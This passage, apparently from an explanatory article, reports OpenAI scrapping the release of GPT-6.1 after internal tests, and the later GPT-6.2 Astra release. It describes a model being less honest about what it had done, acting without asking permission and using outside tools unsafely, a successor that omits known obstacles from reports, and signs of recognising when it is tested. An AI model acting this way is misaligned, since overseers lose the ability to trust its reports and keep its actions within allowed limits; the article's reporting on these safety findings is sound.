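The new evidence came from internal tests. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between getting a model to persist and keeping it within its limits.

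OpenAI had reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. That result did not guarantee similar behaviour in the next version, even one with nearly the same name.

OpenAI made the decision itself, days or weeks before the planned October launch. The press reports don't say when the tests took place, so it is unclear how long the company took to act after finding the problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days later, on 17 November.

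The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a related fault. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The same description covers a smaller model released with it. OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

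The published accounts give no limit on how often a model may misreport its work, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or a lower one. OpenAI may still have been right to release GPT-6.2 and shelve GPT-6.1, since leaving an obstacle out of a report may be much less serious than the dishonesty that stopped GPT-6.1.
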